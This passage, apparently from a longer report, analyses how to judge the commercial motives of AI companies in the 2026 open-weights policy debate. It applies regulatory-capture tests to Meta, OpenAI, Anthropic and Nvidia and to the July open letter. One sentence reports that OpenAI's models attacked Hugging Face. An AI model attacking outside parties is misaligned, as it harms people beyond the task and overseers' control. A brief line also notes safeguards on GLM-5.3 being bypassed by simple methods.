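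Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, take a more favourable view of ordinary judgement, concluding from an experiment that people are extremely sensitive to whether a personal attack is relevant as evidence. They also doubt that jurors can ignore relevant evidence of a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to. If so, telling people to forget who profits from open weights is unlikely to work, and it would be better to explain which claims the profit motive affects.

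### One claim from a closed developer and one from a chip seller

Anthropic sells Claude, so it had a conflict of interest when it reported that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but not Claude's. The conflict alone is not evidence of bad faith. But motivated reasoning could have led its staff to try harder to break the Chinese model than their own. They could also have reported only the methods that Claude happened to resist.

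The part of the claim about GLM-5.3 requires little trust, because outsiders can repeat the test on their own machines. The part about Claude relies more on Anthropic's word, because outsiders can try to get past Claude's safeguards only through a service controlled by Anthropic, which can block their accounts. Anthropic's sales have no bearing on whether it follows from these results that governments should restrict models like GLM-5.3.

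Suppose Nvidia argues for open weights on the grounds that hospitals can run the models on their own machines and keep patients' records private. Nvidia sells chips for those machines, but its premise is true whoever states it. A critic who replies that Nvidia just wants to sell more chips has not addressed the point about patients' records. A better reply would be that criminals can also run the models in private, which Nvidia left out.

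If Nvidia said that its customers had privately reported almost no misuse, readers would have to rely on its word. Nvidia would probably say this whether or not it was true, and customers who misused a model would be unlikely to tell their chip supplier, so the statement would be very weak evidence. A call from Nvidia for limits on open weights would deserve more attention, provided the limits would reduce its sales. That is hard to know because closed developers also buy its chips.

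## How can a claim about someone's motives be tested?

A critic who accuses a company of regulatory capture makes one claim about its intentions and another about what happened to the law, and both need evidence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that accusers often show only that capture is plausible, and they set out the evidence needed to prove it.

### What counts as proof of capture?

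Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that an industry repeatedly and deliberately turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges it should provide three things:

1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

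Showing that a company had a motive or that it benefited is not enough to show that it acted on that motive. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing a few days before the father was murdered, the argument would be a reason to investigate the son but not to convict him. Carpenter and Moss also quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed".

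A revealing document may prove less than it seems to. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law under which the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railways, predicting that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

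By this standard, nobody can yet show that Anthropic has captured the regulation of open weights. The federal government had placed no limit on publishing them by mid-November 2026, so there was no policy change that the company could have caused. Critics can still accuse it of attempting capture, and to prove that they would have to show intent but not success. David Sacks made this accusation when he wrote that Anthropic was running a capture "strategy".

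The same standard applies to companies that want less regulation. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry weakens rules that protect the public. In July 2026, American officials considered restricting Chinese models, technology companies objected, and the administration turned to other measures. Those companies come closer than Anthropic to meeting the third requirement, because they acted openly and probably affected the outcome. But a critic would also have to show that the restrictions would have served the public. Even Amodei, whose company would have faced less competition under a ban, argues that it would not have addressed the dangers he worries about.

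Defining the public interest is the hardest part. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests asking whether an industry has moved policy away from the purpose of the laws Congress has passed. That could work for an agency with an old and clear mandate, such as one that approves medicines. It helps little with open weights, because Congress has not decided what the law should achieve.

Even proof of capture would not always be a reason to abolish a rule. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. For example, if Anthropic shaped a testing law to favour itself, the law might still prevent an epidemic.

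### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews that Wei, Ezell and colleagues held in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and non-profit organisations. The researchers asked which methods AI companies used to influence American policy. The most common answer, given in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or influencing which issues officials discuss. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in ten, and control of the information that reaches officials in nine. Influence over the media and officials' deference to people of high status each came up in seven.

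Stigler's theory suggests that big AI companies want strict rules that keep out competitors. Most interviewees instead feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. One interview covered attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by defining its open-source exemption very broadly. Companies can therefore give a respectable reason for either position, citing "open source" to argue for less regulation or "safety" to argue for more.

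Most of the interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also question whether some accusations of capture are sincere, particularly those from companies that would benefit if people believed them. Their examples include statements by Marc Andreessen, Yann LeCun and Clem Delangue.

The study has limits as evidence about open weights. It covered AI policy in general, and none of the interviewees then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts show how many interviews raised each method, not how well it worked. More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of influence in news coverage of AI. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, similar to those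 of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. Investigators can use such a list to decide where to look, but honest and dishonest companies may both fund research and talk to journalists.

### Six practical tests

Nobody outside a company can observe what its leaders believe, so a test of motive has to rely on what they do, write and pay for. An observation is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation of their motives than under another.

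| Question | What the answer can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the view come before the interest? | If it did, the interest did not create it | The person may have gone into the business because of the view, and the money may since have made it harder to give up |
| Does the view change when the interest changes? | A reversal soon after a commercial change suggests that interest drives the view | New evidence about the technology may have appeared at the same time |
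| Has the party paid a cost for the view? | Profit is a poor explanation for a position that loses money | The cost may be small, or may come back later as a good reputation |
| Do the details of the proposal fit the stated aim or the commercial one? | A detail that helps the business but not the stated aim is suspicious | Most details serve both |
| Do lobbying records and internal documents match the public words? | A clear contradiction is the best evidence of bad faith | Companies choose what to publish, and one email may express only one person's opinion |
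| Would the accuser accept the same inference about an ally? | Whether the accuser applies a consistent rule | It reveals nothing about the accused |

Some parties admit their interest, so nobody needs to uncover it. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, 179 start-ups told the White House in the week of the July letter that access to foreign open models was a matter of commercial survival. The useful question is whether they are right about the effects of a ban.

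Documents can reveal the most about a hidden motive, but few are public. American lobbying disclosures list the bills and issues a company's lobbyists worked on, but don't have to include what the lobbyists asked for. A company that lobbied for an amendment to protect open weights could therefore file much the same report as one that lobbied against it.

The question about allies is the easiest to apply because it needs no documents. The marketing news site PPC Land quotes Sacks as writing that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". If his evidence is that they would profit, then by the same reasoning Nvidia supports open weights only to sell chips. Someone can consistently accept both conclusions, but the evidence shows only that the laboratories and Nvidia have conflicts of interest.

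Kahn reports that Sacks said Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute." This suggests a motive other than financial interest, because someone with that belief would want limits on release even if they owned no shares in Anthropic.

### The order in which companies signed the July letter

The open letter that Microsoft and others published on 24 July 2026 is a useful test of the theory that companies act purely out of commercial interest, because journalists offered explanations for who had signed while the list was still incomplete. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three biggest absentees, as the companies "who would gain most from a crackdown". The theory therefore predicted that companies selling closed models would not sign, while those selling chips, cloud computing and open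 models would.

The first 25 signatories mostly fitted this prediction. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) claimed that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. That is doubtful, because Meta had released its closed model Muse Spark in April and Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its cloud.

The list then changed quickly. Infobae's *Las grandes tecnológicas le escribieron a Washington* (2026) reported that OpenAI's name appeared on the first night and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, endorsed the letter the next day. Information about the later changes comes from IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026), from Willison and from the list on Microsoft's website.

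| Date in 2026 | Number of signatories | Position of the companies in question |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July, at launch | 25 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon absent |
| 24 July, at night | Growing | OpenAI added |
| 25 July | 35 | Google's chief executive endorses the letter, but Google is not yet on the list |
| 26 July | 50 | Google added; Amazon and Anthropic absent |
| 2 August | 235 | Amazon on the list |
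| 3 August | More than 270 | Anthropic still absent |

The prediction was right about Anthropic and wrong about OpenAI and Google. A version of it also failed for Amazon. IT之家 relayed *Forbes*'s explanation that Amazon had commercial reasons for not signing, because it was Anthropic's largest investor. A week later Amazon had signed, and it still owned its stake. By the same reasoning, Microsoft should have stayed away because it is a major investor in OpenAI, yet it hosted the letter.

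A later copy of the letter's signatory list does not show who signed when. PPC Land says the letter had 77 signatories on 24 July, including Google and OpenAI, but the version published that day has 25 names and includes neither company.

Several explanations remain for why OpenAI and Google signed. The first is that their interests are broader than the simple theory assumed. Both publish some open-weight models, and Google sells cloud computing to people who run them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* adds that restrictions on open models could make AI more expensive and slow its adoption, which might also hurt the leading laboratories.

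Another possibility is that OpenAI signed because it had little to lose. Infobae considers the signature a calculation, because staying out of a letter backed by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta would have hurt the company more than joining one that imposes no obligations. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair. Three days before the letter appeared, it had admitted that its models attacked Hugging Face, one of the first signatories.

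OpenAI's leaders may also have agreed with the letter. The day before it came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models, more usage, that is a good thing", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, which appears to reprint a CNBC report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the letter before OpenAI signed it. Both men spoke after the argument about Chinese models had begun, so their remarks don't rule out a strategic motive for signing.

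A commitment that required more of the companies would separate these explanations better. On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members develop and share open security tools. Shivam reports in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that neither Google nor OpenAI joined. That fits the view that they signed the letter because it required little of them. The evidence is weak, though, since a company can sincerely support open weights without wanting to join a group led by Nvidia.

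Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter is consistent with both self-interest and sincere belief. It doesn't publish the weights of its leading models, so it had less to gain from the letter than Google or OpenAI. But Amodei also had a good reason not to sign, because he disagreed with the letter's claims about safeguards and about attack and defence. A company acting only out of self-interest, as Infobae thinks OpenAI did, might have signed anyway and avoided a week of accusations.

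To test the interest theory properly, its supporters would have to say in advance which companies will sign the next letter. They could easily explain any result afterwards. OpenAI may have signed because signing was good publicity, Anthropic may have refused because it had a closed business to protect, and Amazon may have changed its mind because its cloud customers mattered more than its shares. But a theory that can explain both signing and refusing does not predict either, and Noll's warning applies to it.

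### Meta and OpenAI

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, himself gave commercial reasons for open release. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he complained that Apple's rules had restricted what Meta could build for phones and said he did not want to depend on a closed supplier again. He wrote that publishing weights would not undercut Meta's revenue, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". He also argued that open models would make the world safer.

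Meta later changed its approach. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark without publishing the weights, and by July it was offering a new version to outside developers, according to PPC Land. Once Meta had a model to offer to other companies, one of Zuckerberg's reasons for giving models away no longer applied, and Meta kept its best model closed, as the interest theory predicts. It did not abandon open release altogether, since it published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August.

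Some evidence points the other way. In July 2025, nine months before Muse Spark's release, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety risks. Muse Spark therefore didn't break an unconditional promise. But Meta was already spending heavily on a new AI laboratory by then, so the warning did not come before the commercial interest.

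Publishing one model and withholding another doesn't show a company's motive either, because a company worried about misuse would keep its most capable model closed, and so would one that wanted to sell it.

One rare internal document from OpenAI is an email that co-founder Ilya Sutskever sent to Elon Musk and other colleagues in January 2016, a few weeks after the organisation's launch. Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building powerful AI. He was responding to the worry that an unscrupulous person could use published research to build an unsafe system. He also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

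The email supports both theories. At least one of OpenAI's leaders had a safety reason for secrecy in 2016, when the company had no products to protect. But the same leader valued openness partly because it attracted staff. OpenAI also chose what the public would see when it published the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

By 2023 OpenAI was selling access to its models. It withheld technical details from its GPT-4 report, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and so openly admitted mixed motives. On 31 January 2025, 11 days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that the issue was not the company's highest priority. OpenAI published the gpt-oss models that August.

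The timing suggests that competition changed Altman's mind, but it is also compatible with a concern for safety, because R1's release reduced the marginal risk of publishing a similar model. OpenAI bore some cost in developing gpt-oss and giving it away, but did not give away its best model.

The interest theory does not easily explain OpenAI's earlier lobbying. The Signal (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI all lobbied heavily against California's SB 1047. If OpenAI's main aim had been to burden open competitors, it would have had a reason to support a bill that made their releases legally risky. But the bill would also have applied to OpenAI, so its opposition is evidence against only this one selfish motive.

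### Anthropic and Nvidia

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports the accusation that Anthropic wants to protect its closed models from competition, which Anthropic denies. Amodei's worries about powerful AI may be older than the company. Raymond (2026), in *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り*, writes that he has argued for regulation since he worked at OpenAI, but gives no source. Amodei points to an essay from January 2026, six months before Kimi K3. The essay shows that he did not invent his position in response to that model, but Anthropic had already been selling closed models for years, so it does not show that he held the position before he had a commercial interest in it.

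Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, suggests that when the government restricted Anthropic's model in June, Anthropic made the same case as the letter's signatories. A company that objected only to restrictions on itself would look self-interested. But Amodei also opposed a ban on his Chinese competitors' models, so the charge of inconsistency is only partly fair.

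Amodei's opposition to that ban is the best evidence that Anthropic's position on open weights is not purely commercial. He acknowledged that the ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", and Anthropic was one of those companies. But he had little to lose by opposing it. Most of the industry had already come out against restrictions, and supporting them would have confirmed what his critics were saying.

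The company has lost more over other positions. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes how the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A judge blocked the blacklisting in March. This shows that Anthropic will sometimes risk losing business over a principle, but the principle had nothing to do with open weights. Axios also mentions the nearly three weeks when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, but that is a worse example because the restrictions followed Anthropic's claim that a security flaw was less serious than the White House thought. Caution can also be good for business. Axios credits it with helping Anthropic take the lead, and the company's customers pay premium prices.

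The details of Anthropic's proposals fit both a commercial motive and a concern for safety. AI Central argues, correctly, that the proposals match the company's commercial position, since chip controls and action against distillation protect what companies like Anthropic spend on training. But both measures would also slow the authoritarian governments that Amodei says he fears. Mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic too, although passing would be harder for open models. A detail that protected Anthropic from competitors without making anyone safer would be stronger evidence of a commercial motive.

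The most serious allegation concerns private lobbying. PPC Land cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the Trump administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models. The source did not name a laboratory, and "allies" could mean almost anyone. But if records showed that Anthropic had made such a proposal, Amodei's statement that the company had never advocated a ban would be false, and the charge of bad faith would be strong.

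Nvidia is the simplest case, because its position matches its interest at every point. Tom's Hardware explains that companies often run open models on their own machines or through smaller cloud providers, which, unlike Google and Amazon, have no chips of their own to use instead of Nvidia's. In June 2026 Nvidia released an open-weight model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters. Developing it cost money, but each company that adopts it might buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models.

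As a test of Huang's motives, a reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article challenged him to open Nvidia's software so that rivals' chips could run it equally well. Many AI programs depend on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for its chips, which makes it harder for customers to switch to a competitor. In the letter it signed, Nvidia praised open weights for freeing customers from dependence on one supplier, and the same argument applies to chips. Keeping CUDA closed shows that Nvidia hasn't applied the principle where doing so would be expensive, though it doesn't prove that Huang is insincere about models.

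There is little evidence against a self-interested motive in Nvidia's case. Huang says the world needs closed frontier models as well as open ones, but closed developers are among Nvidia's biggest customers. He did risk annoying Anthropic, which uses Nvidia's chips, but Anthropic can't easily do without them.

| Company | How much of its record on open weights commercial interest explains | Evidence of a belief that interest does not explain | What would change the verdict |
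|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Most | Weak | Internal tests showing whether Muse Spark was too dangerous to publish |
| OpenAI | Most, especially the timing of its changes | Weak to moderate, mainly the 2016 email | Records of why it decided to publish gpt-oss and sign the letter |
| Anthropic | Most, but not its opposition to a ban on Chinese models | Weak to moderate, because that opposition was cheap | Records of what its lobbyists asked for in private |
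| Nvidia | All | None found | Support for openness where it would reduce chip sales |

None of the four verdicts establishes bad faith. Huang may believe every word of the letter, but he would probably have acted the same way if he did not.

### Why the tests often cannot decide

People's beliefs often match their interests, because people choose employers whose views they share and companies prefer to hire people who believe in what they sell. So even if every employee of a closed developer wanted limits on release, that would not show that their salaries had changed their minds.

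One way to test a claim about someone's motives is to see whether their views change when they change jobs. Yann LeCun defended open models while he worked for Meta, and still did so in June 2026, after he had left and Meta had released a closed model. His opinion evidently did not depend on his Meta salary. The test is imperfect because his own start-up may now give him a new reason to favor openness.

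A company may also not have a single motive. Altman admitted that his colleagues disagreed about open source. Four days after the July letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another one, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Willison describes. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. A person can sign that letter and still support open weights, but the two letters show that saying "OpenAI wants" something explains little unless the speaker says who at OpenAI wants it.

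A lack of proof does not show that a company is innocent. Carpenter and Moss recognise that requiring evidence of intent means missing some real cases of capture, because companies rarely write down that they are working against the public. They accept this because they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. Their standard suits a public accusation that a company is corrupting the law, but it would be too strict for a regulator deciding whether to rely on a company's unpublished safety tests, since a conflict of interest is reason enough to ask for a second opinion.
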